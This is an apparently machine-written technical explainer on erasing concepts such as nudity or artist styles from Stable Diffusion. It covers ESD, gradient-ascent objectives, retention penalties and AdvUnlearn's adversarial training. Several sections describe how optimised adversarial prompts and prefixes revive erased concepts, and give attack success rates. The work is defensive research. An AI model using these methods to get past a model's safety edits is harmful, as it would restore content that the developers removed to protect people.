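# Adversarial objectives in concept unlearning for text-to-image models

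## What is concept erasure, and why do erased concepts come back?

Concept erasure, or concept unlearning, changes a text-to-image model so that it stops producing one target concept, such as nudity or a painter's style, but still produces everything else. Several of the best-known methods date from 2023, and by the end of that year other researchers had shown that an erased concept often returns when someone searches for the right prompt. Adversarial methods therefore include a similar search in training. They look for the current model's worst case, which may be a prompt that brings the target concept back or a harmless concept that the erasure damages, and update the model to correct it.

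Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort erasure methods into three families: fine-tuning, which adjusts weights over many small steps; closed-form editing, which computes the new weights in one calculation; and inference-time interventions, which leave the weights unchanged. Adversarial objectives belong mostly to fine-tuning because their repeated search requires a training loop.

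### From prompt to image

Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion, usually version 1.4. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced to reduce computation. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and the most powerful took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days to train. A latent diffusion model relies on an autoencoder, which is trained first. The encoder compresses an image into a much smaller array, called the latent, and the decoder turns a latent back into an image. The diffusion model then works on latents instead of pixels.

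To train the generator, one takes the latent of a real image, picks a timestep $t$ between 1 and $T$, and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, more of it the larger $t$ is. A network with the UNet architecture receives the noisy latent $z_t$, the timestep and the image's caption $c$, and estimates the noise. This estimate is the noise prediction, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Training minimises its squared error:

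$$\mathbb{E}_{z,c,t,\epsilon}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2\right]$$

Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise $z_T$. At each timestep, the model uses its noise prediction to get a slightly cleaner latent, then passes the final latent, $z_0$, to the decoder.

The prompt comes in through a text encoder, in Stable Diffusion usually that of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, its embedding, and the UNet reads the embedding through cross-attention layers, which compute

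$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image features, while the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt embedding. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes this as letting each location in the image attend to the parts of the prompt that matter there. Text reaches the image through the matrices that produce $K$ and $V$, and many erasure methods edit those matrices.

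Sampling adds one more device, which erasure later turns around. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, blank out the condition at random during training, so that a single network learns a conditional prediction and also an unconditional one, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)$, for the empty prompt. At each sampling step they run both and extrapolate. In the notation that erasure papers use:

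$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

The bracketed term is what conditioning on $c$ adds to the noise prediction, and it gives the direction towards the concept. Scaling it up produces images that fit the prompt better but vary less. Ho and Salimans motivate the formula with an implicit classifier, $p(c \mid z) \propto p(z \mid c)/p(z)$, which is never trained but follows from the conditional and unconditional predictions by Bayes' rule. They note that with real, imperfect networks, the bracketed term is in general not the exact gradient of any classifier.

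### Why developers edit the weights

The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that censored explicit images after generation, but its code and weights were public, so anyone could switch the filter off. Developers can instead remove explicit images from the training data and retrain from scratch. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained this way, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. This helped only modestly. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 risky prompts through both versions, and a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Users also complained that image quality had dropped. Removal requests can also arrive at any time, and Kumari (2023) points out in *Ablating Concepts in Text to Image Diffusion Models* that retraining from scratch for each one takes too much compute.

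Editing the weights of a finished model avoids retraining it from scratch, and users cannot delete the safeguard because it is not a separate component. Gandikota and colleagues made the stronger claim, which later work tested, that their erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

Researchers test erasure on three tasks. In nudity removal, the target concept can appear in images whose prompts never mention it. In style removal, the target is usually tied to an artist's name, with Van Gogh as the standard example. In object removal, the target is a class such as "church" or "parachute", most often from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes.

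### The ESD loss

The method of Gandikota and colleagues is Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, and later defences borrow its loss so often that it is worth deriving. Write $\theta_0$ for the original weights, which stay frozen, $\theta$ for the weights under training, and $c_e$ for the target concept. The aim is a model that makes an image less probable the more strongly the original model would associate it with $c_e$:

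$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c_e \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Now take the logarithm and its gradient with respect to the image $x$. Bayes' rule gives $P(c_e \mid x) = P(x \mid c_e)P(c_e)/P(x)$, and $P(c_e)$ drops out because it does not depend on $x$. What remains is

$$\nabla \log P_{\theta_0}(x) - \eta\,[\nabla \log P_{\theta_0}(x \mid c_e) - \nabla \log P_{\theta_0}(x)] .$$

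A diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to a scale factor, an estimate of just such a gradient. So each gradient can give way to a noise prediction of the frozen model, and the expression becomes a training goal:

$$\epsilon_{\text{goal}} = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing,t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c_e,t) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing,t)]$$

The leading term is what the original model would predict with no prompt at all. The bracket is the direction towards the target concept, the same one as in classifier-free guidance, and the minus sign reverses it. With $\eta = 1$ the goal lies as far from the unconditional prediction as the original conditional one, on the opposite side. The ESD loss pulls the edited model's prediction for the target concept to this point:

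$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c_e) = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_e,t) - \epsilon_{\text{goal}}\|_2^2\right]$$

Guidance at sampling time multiplies the effect. If the edited model matched its target exactly and its unconditional prediction were unchanged, a guidance scale of $\alpha$ would push each step away from the concept by $\alpha\eta$ times the bracketed term, or 7.5 times that term at a common setting. Ho and Salimans' caveat also applies to this derivation, which uses the same implicit classifier.

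Training needs no images. Gandikota and colleagues prompt the edited model with $c_e$ to generate partly denoised latents, run the frozen model on them with and without the prompt, combine the two predictions and take a gradient step. They do this 1,000 times with a batch size of 1. They also found that the erasure depends on which weights they train. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so the erasure depends on the prompt and suits named artists. ESD-u trains the remaining UNet layers and suppresses the concept whether or not the prompt names it, which is necessary for erasing nudity.

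ESD worked well on ordinary prompts. On the 4,703 risky prompts, it reduced the number of flagged images from 796 to 134. In a separate study, 13 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely an image was to be by a given artist. ESD-x images scored 1.12 on average, against 3.21 for the unedited model's imitations. Results for objects were less consistent. Across ten classes, the share of images that a classifier recognised as the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but for "church" it fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the model still drew the buildings, without the crosses. Erasing one class also lowered recognition of the other nine, from 78.2% to 63.2% on average.

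Raising $\eta$ erases more of the target concept but also does more damage to unrelated ones. For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues report that 83% of cases were erased at $\eta = 1$, 88% at 3 and 92% at 10, while classification accuracy on unrelated objects fell by 7%, 14% and 34%.

ESD is still a standard baseline. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), for example, runs ESD-x with 200 steps per concept. But ESD was designed for an older generation of image models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls it fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which samples by flow matching, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) instead treats erasure in flow-matching models as reward optimisation. Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may therefore not apply to current systems.

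### How researchers score an erasure

An evaluation has to establish whether the target concept is gone and whether the rest is intact.

Prompts for the target concept usually come from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), the set of 4,703 prompts behind the counts above. It covers categories such as nudity, violence and illegal activity, and many of its prompts contain no explicit word. The usual metric is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts after which a classifier finds the target concept in the image. A lower ASR is better for the defence. The classifier varies by task. *To Generate or Not* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses the detector NudeNet for nudity, a vision transformer fine-tuned on paintings for style, and an ImageNet classifier for objects. Its ASR for nudity covers 142 I2P prompts, including prompts that already succeed without an attack. A high ASR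 can therefore mean that the attack is strong or that the erasure was already incomplete, and only the rate without an attack can show which.

For everything else, researchers generate images from the captions of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and compute two scores. For the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), an image classifier turns every generated image and every reference image into a list of features. FID is the distance between the two sets' feature distributions, so a lower score means the sets are more alike. The CLIP score measures how well each image matches its own prompt, which FID does not, and a higher score means a better match. The CLIP score does not show whether the images have become repetitive.

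Both scores average over a broad range of ordinary subjects, so they can hide damage to a few of them. The nudity-erased ESD model with $\eta = 1$ had a better FID than the original, 13.68 against 14.50, and almost the same CLIP score, although it had lost 7% in accuracy on objects. Gandikota and colleagues suspect that the FID improved because COCO contains no nudity. The absolute values also depend on the test set-up. Unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4 has a CLIP score of 0.1592 in their paper and 0.311 in the paper discussed next, so only comparisons within one paper are safe.

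### Why the concept comes back

In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, which introduced the defence AdvUnlearn, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used ESD to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4. They then attacked the edited model with adversarial prompts, which are optimised to make an edited model produce the erased concept. The attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, requires access to the edited model's weights and succeeded on 104 of 142 prompts (73.24%). Its inventors had measured 76.05% on their own copy of ESD. This weakness was hard to see from the ordinary scores, as FID had risen only from 16.7 to 18.18 and the CLIP score had fallen only from 0.311 to 0.302.

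How much of this is the attack's doing shows best in the other two tasks, where Zhang, Jia and colleagues report ESD's failure rate with and without it, on 50 prompts per concept:

| Target concept | ASR without attack | ASR with UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (classifier's first guess) | 2% | 32% |
| Van Gogh (among its first three) | 16% | 76% |
| Church | 14% | 60% |
| Parachute | 4% | 54% |
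| Tench | 2% | 36% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 24% |

The attack changes the text but not the weights, so any concept it recovers must still have been in the edited model. Fine-tuning had stopped the usual prompts from producing images of these concepts, but it had not removed the model's ability to make them.

This can happen because the loss directly constrains the UNet at only one prompt embedding. The expectation in $\ell_{\text{ESD}}$ is over noisy latents and timesteps, but the prompt is always $c_e$. The UNet accepts any embedding in a continuous, high-dimensional space, and its behaviour elsewhere in that space depends on how the weight changes generalise. They generalise considerably to prompts written by people, since flagged images on I2P dropped from 796 to 134 even though many of its prompts contain no explicit word. But an optimiser with access to the weights searches for embeddings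 where the changes fail to generalise, and in a space that large it would be surprising if none existed.

The ESD loss also has no term that keeps the edited model close to the original on other prompts, so training does nothing to limit the damage to French horns or golf balls when the target concept is a church. *CRCE* (2025) describes ESD's key limitation as removing the specified concept without regard to related or unrelated ones. One way to address both faults is to find the prompts where the model behaves worst and train on them.

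### Adversarial training in image classification

That repair has a history. Image classifiers can fail on pictures with tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels, and Madry and colleagues gave the standard defence its general form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They begin by fixing an attack model, a precise statement of the changes $\delta$ that an attacker may make, and then solve

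$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

where $L$ is the classification loss for image $x$ with label $y$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes. The maximisation is the inner problem: find the change that hurts the current model most. The minimisation is the outer problem: update the weights against that change. Training alternates between the two, because an update that fixes one weakness may expose another. The protection reaches only as far as the search did. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that adding adversarial examples to the training data offers no guarantee against new kinds of attack.

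A classifier that resists altered images also tends to get more unaltered ones wrong. TRADES, a method from 2019, balances these two goals with a weighted loss. One term rewards accuracy on clean images, and the other penalises any difference between the model's outputs on a clean image and on its worst altered copy. In concept erasure, the prompt replaces the pixels as the thing being altered, and the quality of harmless images replaces clean accuracy. The attack model is harder to define for prompts, because a small enough bound on pixel changes keeps a photograph recognisably the same, but prompts have no natural limit of this kind. Whoever designs the defence has to decide what the inner search may alter and how far.

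## What does it mean to maximise the loss on a target while preserving the rest?

The most literal erasure objective takes the loss from the model's original training, reverses its sign for the target concept, and adds a penalty for departing from the original model on a retain set, a collection of prompts whose outputs should stay the same:

$$\min_\theta\; -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_e,t)\|_2^2\right] \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{C}_{\text{retain}}}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c,t)\|_2^2\right]$$

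Minimising the negative of the denoising error maximises that error, so researchers call this gradient ascent. The weight $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises departures on the retain set. In *Model Integrity when Unlearning with T2I Diffusion Models*, Schioppa, Hoogeboom and Heek (2024) trained models on this objective with $\beta = 10$. AdvUnlearn keeps the penalty but replaces the ascent term.

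### Why plain ascent is unstable

Squared error has a minimum of zero but no maximum. The prediction can always move further from the true noise, so the ascent term has no minimum and training has no natural end. The ascent also speeds up as the error grows, because the gradient of the squared error with respect to the prediction is $2(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon)$. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports a similar defect in language models, where the loss on retained text exploded within tens of steps under plain ascent.

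Gradient ascent also gives the model no particular prediction to move toward. It pushes the prediction away from the noise that was added, in the direction of the model's existing error. In a well-trained model, that error may have little to do with what makes a picture a Van Gogh.

The damage spreads because every prompt passes through the same weights. Suppose a linear layer $W$ receives prompt embeddings, such as a key or value projection in cross-attention. A gradient step on the target's embedding $c_e$ changes the layer by $\Delta W = g\,c_e^\top$ for some vector $g$, so the output for a retained concept's embedding $c$ changes by $g\,(c_e^\top c)$. If the two embeddings have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the retained concept's output moves 0.8 times as far as the target's. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) treats such overlap between a target and its neighbours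 as a limit on erasure in general, but gradient ascent makes the damage worse because it has no stopping point.

*Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Le and colleagues, 2024) reports that using ascent to remove the class "airplane" from a small diffusion model severely damaged the model without fully removing the class. The model was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. FID on the other classes rose from 9.63 to 76.73, and precision, a measure of how realistic the images are, fell from 0.40 to 0.08. A classifier's average probability for "airplane" on images that should no longer show one fell only from 0.97 to 0.61.

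Schioppa and colleagues ran a larger test on a two-billion-parameter text-to-image model they had trained themselves. They removed a celebrity, the style of Van Gogh and the category "cat". The table gives FID and, in brackets, the share of images in which a classifier still found the target. The unedited model's FID was 9.21.

| Method | Celebrity | Van Gogh | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent alone | 10.8 (1.56%) | 23.3 (0.06%) | 101.0 (48.88%) |
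| Ascent with retention penalty | 9.3 (2.34%) | 9.4 (2.47%) | 11.3 (0.64%) |
| ESD | 12.1 (0.78%) | 14.2 (0.90%) | 23.1 (47.57%) |

Ascent alone did more harm for larger concepts, such as cats, which fill far more of the training data than one celebrity does. The retention penalty removed most of this harm, and for cats it also coincided with much better erasure. ESD, which has a bounded loss but no retention penalty, did better than plain ascent on two of the three tasks but still lost a great deal of quality, so a bounded loss does not replace a retention penalty.

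The good results in the middle row depend on stopping training in time. If the network can keep worsening its prediction for cats without disturbing the retain set, the full objective still falls indefinitely. Schioppa and colleagues inspected sample images every 100 steps and stopped when the images no longer changed. They could not choose what the model would draw instead, and got a sketch for Van Gogh and a "blob of fur" for the cat. They also tested only ordinary prompts, so their figures don't measure how well the erasure would withstand an attack.

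Capping the ascent does not rescue it. As a baseline for a different method, Kumari minimised

$$\max\big(1 - \mathcal{L}(x^*, c_e),\, 0\big) + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|_2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training loss on images $x^*$ of the target. The reward for a larger error stops once the error reaches 1. Even so, the model drifted towards noisy images as training went on, and concepts close to the target suffered. One likely reason is where the cap sits. The added noise has a variance of 1, so if the error is an average over coordinates, a network that always predicted zero would score about 1. A network at the cap may therefore have stopped denoising altogether.

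Ascent has done better as part of a larger method. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) reports that an ascent component improved nudity removal over a plain baseline without harming unrelated concepts. *BARRIER* (2026) compared three objectives for forgetting a CIFAR-10 class, each with the same protection term and at its own best settings. Ascent erased the class completely and kept 99.00% accuracy on the retained classes, with an FID of 20.32. Relabelling the class at random erased 95.20% and gave a better FID of 12.02. Matching the class to the unconditional prediction, which is a bounded goal, did worst on the retained classes, with 89.97% accuracy and an FID of 31.85. I conclude only that the protection term can matter more than the choice of erasure loss, not that ascent is safe.

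### Giving the target somewhere to go

The usual fix is to train the noise prediction towards a specific value instead of pushing it as far as possible from the true noise. The loss is then the squared distance to that value, which cannot fall below zero.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the original model's unconditional prediction be $(0, 0)$ and its prediction for the target concept $(1, 0.5)$. With $\eta = 1$, the ESD goal derived earlier is

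$$(0,0) - \big[(1,0.5)-(0,0)\big] = (-1,-0.5).$$

Before training, the edited model still predicts $(1, 0.5)$, so the loss is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. Suppose the prediction can move freely and gradient descent uses a step size of 0.1. Each step then cuts the remaining distance by 20%, so the loss falls to about 0.06 after ten steps and then approaches 0.

For ascent, suppose the noise actually added was $(1, 0)$. The error starts at 0.25, and each step multiplies the distance by 1.2. After ten steps the error is 9.6, and after fifty it is about 20 million. The prediction has moved only along the second coordinate, although the concept's direction is $(1, 0.5)$.

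Reversing the concept's direction is one of several possible goals. Many methods choose a replacement concept $c_r$, whose output the model should give when asked for the target. Kim and Qi write the general form as

$$\min_\theta \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_e,t) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c_r,t)\|_2^2 .$$

Kumari's main method works this way, usually replacing the target with a broader category, so "Grumpy Cat" becomes "cat" and a Van Gogh painting becomes a painting. It can either match the two noise predictions, as in the formula, or train with the ordinary loss on target prompts paired with images of the replacement. Matching predictions converged faster and erased the target at least as well. Kumari varied the replacement only for Grumpy Cat, and the exact choice mattered little, since "British Shorthair cat" and "Felidae" both worked.

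Wu and colleagues' method, EraseDiff, can also use random noise as the goal, training the network's prediction for the target towards fresh uniform noise instead of the noise that was added. If the fresh noise is unrelated to the image, the network can do no better than predict the noise's average, a constant that carries no information about the image. On the airplane task, this gave an FID of 7.61 and a classifier probability of 0.22. The result did not extend to cats in Schioppa and colleagues' model, where EraseDiff gave an FID of 8.3 but a classifier still found cats in 88.24% of the images.

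The same toy numbers allow a comparison, with $(0.8, 0.1)$ as an invented prediction for a closely related replacement concept and noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

| Goal for the target's prediction | Position | Loss at the start | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, $\eta = 1$ | $(-1, -0.5)$ | 5 | 0 |
| Unconditional prediction | $(0, 0)$ | 1.25 | 0 |
| Close replacement concept | $(0.8, 0.1)$ | 0.2 | 0 |
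| Uniform noise | average $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Ascent | none | −0.25 | none |

The starting loss measures how far the prediction has to move, and *CoreUnlearn* (2026) notes that a higher starting loss goes with a less well-preserved model. A nearby replacement should therefore do less damage than a reversed direction, but it may leave more of the target in the model.

### Ways to preserve the rest

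The penalty in the general objective pushes the edited model's noise prediction to match the original's on every retain prompt. Schioppa and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on retained images. The original training data was unavailable, so the model had to generate its own. Matching gave a lower FID than ordinary training, by 3.8 for the celebrity, 1.4 for the artist and 3.9 for the cat. A plausible explanation is that ordinary training pulls the model towards its own generated images, while matching only penalises departures from the original model's predictions.

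A matching penalty protects the concepts that its retain prompts cover. When Schioppa and colleagues mapped Van Gogh to a plain grey background, the model's Vermeer paintings kept their content but came out in greyscale, despite a penalty on general prompts. To address this, they had a language model write 1,024 prompts on related subjects and added the 256 closest to the target as a separate retention term.

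A different approach penalises changes to the weights, which needs no list of prompts. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the justification. For a weight change $\Delta\theta$, a second-order approximation bounds the rise in the loss $L^r$ on retained concepts:

$$L^r(\theta_0+\Delta\theta) - L^r(\theta_0) \;\lesssim\; \|\nabla L^r\|\,\|\Delta\theta\| + \tfrac12\,\|H\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2 ,$$

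where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A small change can do only limited harm, whichever method produced it. But the bound treats every direction in weight space as equally dangerous, and erasure has to move some weights. Selective Amnesia, a method from 2023, therefore weights the penalty by Fisher information, an estimate of how much each weight matters to the model's output. This is expensive: Wu and colleagues timed it at 140 minutes on the airplane task, against 12.7 for EraseDiff. Schioppa and colleagues found in early experiments that they could drop the Fisher term.

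Developers can also restrict which weights change, as ESD-x and ESD-u do. SalUn computes a mask that confines the update to the weights most relevant to the target. In Schioppa and colleagues' tests, adding this mask to ESD changed FID by about 1 at most, so the restriction preserved little by itself. Restricting the update can also weaken the erasure. When Kumari tuned only the text embedding, slightly misspelt prompts still produced the target.

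*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes a stricter method, SPEED, which confines the weight update $\Delta W$ to the null space of the retained concepts. For each of their embeddings $c$, $\Delta W c = 0$, so the edited layer's output for them is unchanged. Each additional linearly independent embedding reduces the number of directions available for the erasure.

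Any penalty needs a weight, and a fixed weight often balances erasure and retention badly. *Boosting Alignment for Post-Unlearning Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that one of the two gradients, erasure or retention, is usually much larger than the other and dominates their sum. Wu and colleagues tracked the gradients' directions during training and found that updates that helped retention tended to hurt erasure, and vice versa. EraseDiff recalculates the weight at every step so that each update still reduces the erasure loss. *EraseAnything++* (2026) instead gives retention priority, pursuing erasure while allowing the retention loss to rise only within a set tolerance.

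### What the adversary can search for

Each of these objectives contains up to three kinds of prompt, for the target, the retain set and the replacement concept. The designer fixes all of these prompts or draws them at random, so none of the objectives is adversarial. An adversarial method searches for at least one kind of prompt.

An adversarial objective can be used to search for a prompt that revives the target. Sometimes an ordinary phrase is enough. After Kumari erased Van Gogh's style, using the title of *The Starry Night* as a prompt still produced the painting. AdvUnlearn looks for such prompts and trains on them. RACE is a similar defence that fine-tunes the UNet against altered embeddings of the target.

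It can search for the retained concept that the erasure harms most, in general form

$$\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c,t)\|_2^2 .$$

A random draw from a broad retain set may seldom include Vermeer, but this search would find him if he were the painter most affected by the erasure. Adversarial preservation uses this kind of search to protect the concepts most sensitive to erasure.

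Or it can search for the replacement concept, as the later method AGE does, instead of leaving the choice to whoever runs the training.

Adversarial training for image classifiers is a zero-sum game, because attacker and defender share one loss. In concept erasure, the attacker looks for a prompt $c'$ that minimises the distance between the edited model's prediction and the original model's prediction for the target,

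$$\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c_e,t)\|_2^2 .$$

A defender that strictly opposed the attacker would have to maximise the same distance, which is ascent again, with no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in AdvUnlearn with a two-level problem in which each side has its own loss. The attacker minimises the distance, and the defender minimises the ESD loss at the prompt the attacker found. In the toy example, the attacker's target prediction is $(1, 0.5)$ and the defender's is $(-1, -0.5)$. At the defender's target the attacker's loss is 5, and raising it further would not reduce the defender's loss.

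AdvUnlearn, RACE and AGE all minimise bounded losses in the outer problem. They train the edited model's predictions towards finite goals instead of maximising the denoising error on the target concept.

Because the attacker and defender have separate losses, the best prompt for the attacker may also differ from the worst one for the defender. Suppose one prompt produces the prediction $(1, 0.5)$ and another produces $(1, 1.5)$. The attacker prefers the first because it matches the original target exactly, even though its ESD loss is only 5 and the second's is 8. A zero-sum search on the ESD loss would pick the second, whether or not its image showed the target concept.

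## How does AdvUnlearn train against adversarial prompts?

AdvUnlearn combines the attacker's loss and the defender's loss in one training loop. Zhang and colleagues write the two-level problem as

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_u(\theta, c^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c^* = \arg\min_{\|c'-c_e\|_0 \le k} \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, c'),$$

where $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is the attacker's loss from the previous section, the average squared distance between the edited model's prediction for $c'$ and the original model's prediction for $c_e$.

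Under the constraint, the search may change up to $k$ tokens (the word pieces into which the text encoder splits a prompt), with no limit on how much each one changes. In practice, AdvUnlearn puts a prefix before the target's name and searches over the prefix's embedding, which is a list of numbers. These numbers need not match any word in the vocabulary, so the search can find prefixes that nobody could type.

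The outer loss adds a retention penalty to the ESD loss:

$$\ell_u(\theta, c^*) = \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{C}_{\text{retain}}}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c,t)\|_2^2\right].$$

If the notation is read literally, $c^*$ replaces $c_e$ everywhere in the ESD loss, including in the frozen model's prediction. The edited model then learns to reverse the original model's prediction for the prefixed prompt. That prompt still contains the target's name, so the original model probably predicts something close to the target and the training goal changes little.

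The earlier two-dimensional example shows why the search helps. The original model predicts $(1, 0.5)$ for the target, and the ESD goal is $(-1, -0.5)$. Suppose ordinary ESD has finished and the edited model predicts exactly $(-1, -0.5)$ for the plain prompt. The ESD loss there is 0, so further training on that prompt does nothing. Suppose the search then finds a prefix with which the model still predicts $(0.9, 0.4)$. The attack loss is only 0.02. If the goal has stayed the same, the ESD loss at the prefixed prompt is $1.9^2 + 0.9^2 = 4.42$, so training on that prompt can correct the model further.

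### One training iteration

With the published settings, each iteration has four steps:

1. Start from a random prefix embedding. Any prefix from the previous iteration is gone.
2. Hold the model's weights fixed and take 30 gradient steps on the prefix, with a step size of 0.001, to reduce the attack loss.
3. Compute the ESD loss at the prefixed prompt with $\eta = 1$. Draw five prompts from the retain set, compute the retention penalty on them and multiply it by $\gamma$, which is 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects.
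4. Update the weights once on the sum, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

Training repeats this 1,000 times, so it takes 30,000 steps on prefixes and 1,000 on the model. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of prefix steps per repeat, erasure improved up to about 30 steps and then levelled off.

The retain set contains 243 prompts of the form "a photo of" followed by an object class. The classes come from ImageNet or COCO, and the main experiments use COCO. Training samples each prompt about 20 times over a full run.

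Some of these prompts could weaken the erasure, because a penalty that protects images close to the target also protects part of the target. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a large language model to screen the list. When erasing an object, they asked it to find prompts likely to produce the object or a synonym. For nudity, they asked it to find any prompt likely to lead to sensitive images, including those that emphasise attractive clothing or particular body parts.

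### What each component costs

Zhang and colleagues built AdvUnlearn up in stages on nudity removal and reported the trade-offs at each stage. They measured attack success rate (ASR) with UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimises a different loss from the one in AdvUnlearn's inner problem.

| Weights trained | Adversarial prompts | Retain set | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | no | no | 100% | 16.70 |
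| UNet (ESD) | no | no | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| UNet | yes | no | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| UNet (AdvUnlearn) | yes | yes | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| Text encoder (ESD) | no | no | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| Text encoder (AdvUnlearn) | yes | yes | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Adding adversarial prompts to ESD lowers the ASR by 29.8 points, to 43.48%, and raises FID by 8.3. No whole number out of 142 test prompts gives 43.48%, so that figure may be a misprint or come from a slightly different test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ESD's lack of a retention penalty does more harm under adversarial training.

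Adding the retain set improves FID by 6.6 points but raises ASR by 21.3 points. After both changes, the attack succeeds on 92 prompts, compared with 104 for plain ESD, which is a small gain for a much longer training run. On the UNet, the retention penalty and the adversarial prompts seem to require conflicting updates to the same weights.

Training the text encoder instead of the UNet has a much larger effect, lowering the ASR from 64.79% to 21.13% (30 successful prompts) with the same two additions. FID also improves slightly. AdvUnlearn therefore trains the text encoder in all its main experiments. Receler, an earlier method, applied adversarial training to small adapters inside the UNet.

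Using the ESD loss on the text encoder with no retention penalty gives the lowest ASR in the table, but by far the worst images. A model can resist attack by losing most of its ability to generate images. EraseDiff and ScissorHands (which resets and retrains the weights most sensitive to the target) are extreme examples. Their ASRs for nudity were 2.11% and 7.04%, but their FIDs were 233.31 and 128.53, and they produced similar images regardless of the prompt. SalUn was a stronger competitor, with an ASR of 11.27%, but its FID was still high at 33.62.

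The table doesn't include a text encoder trained with the ESD loss and the retain set but without adversarial prompts. The two text-encoder rows differ in both the adversarial search and the retention penalty, and the ASR is higher when both are added. The table therefore shows that adversarial prompts clearly help on the UNet, but not how much the final 21.13% depends on them.

### Why the text encoder may suit the task

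The simplest argument for defending the text encoder is that a text attack can reach the UNet only through it. If the encoder gives every phrasing of the target concept a harmless embedding, the UNet never receives an embedding that would lead it to generate that concept. A defence in the UNet has to handle every embedding the encoder might produce.

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, a later method that also trains only the text encoder, make this argument precise. With the UNet frozen, the chance that an image shows the target depends on the prompt only through its embedding $z$. Call this chance $h(z)$. Let $R_{\text{target}}$ be its average over prompts for the target and $R_{\text{harmless}}$ its average over harmless prompts. Then

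$$R_{\text{target}} \le R_{\text{harmless}} + \sup_{\phi}\left|\Pr_{\text{target}}[\phi(z)=1] - \Pr_{\text{harmless}}[\phi(z)=1]\right|,$$

where $\phi$ ranges over a class of yes-or-no tests on the embedding. The proof is short. An average of $h$ equals the integral, over thresholds $s$ from 0 to 1, of the probability that $h(z) > s$. Each threshold is one of the tests, so at no threshold can the two probabilities differ by more than the last term. If harmless prompts show the target 1% of the time, and no test separates the two groups by more than 5 percentage points, then prompts for the target show it at most 6% of the time.

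The bound holds for prompts drawn from the distribution that defines $R_{\text{target}}$. An attacker chooses a prompt outside that distribution, so aligning ordinary prompts does not by itself guarantee robustness. AdvUnlearn's inner search addresses such prompts.

Zhang and colleagues give further reasons. They expect the encoder to converge faster than the UNet because it has fewer parameters, although gradients must still pass back through the UNet to reach it. They also cite evidence on where Stable Diffusion stores visual knowledge.

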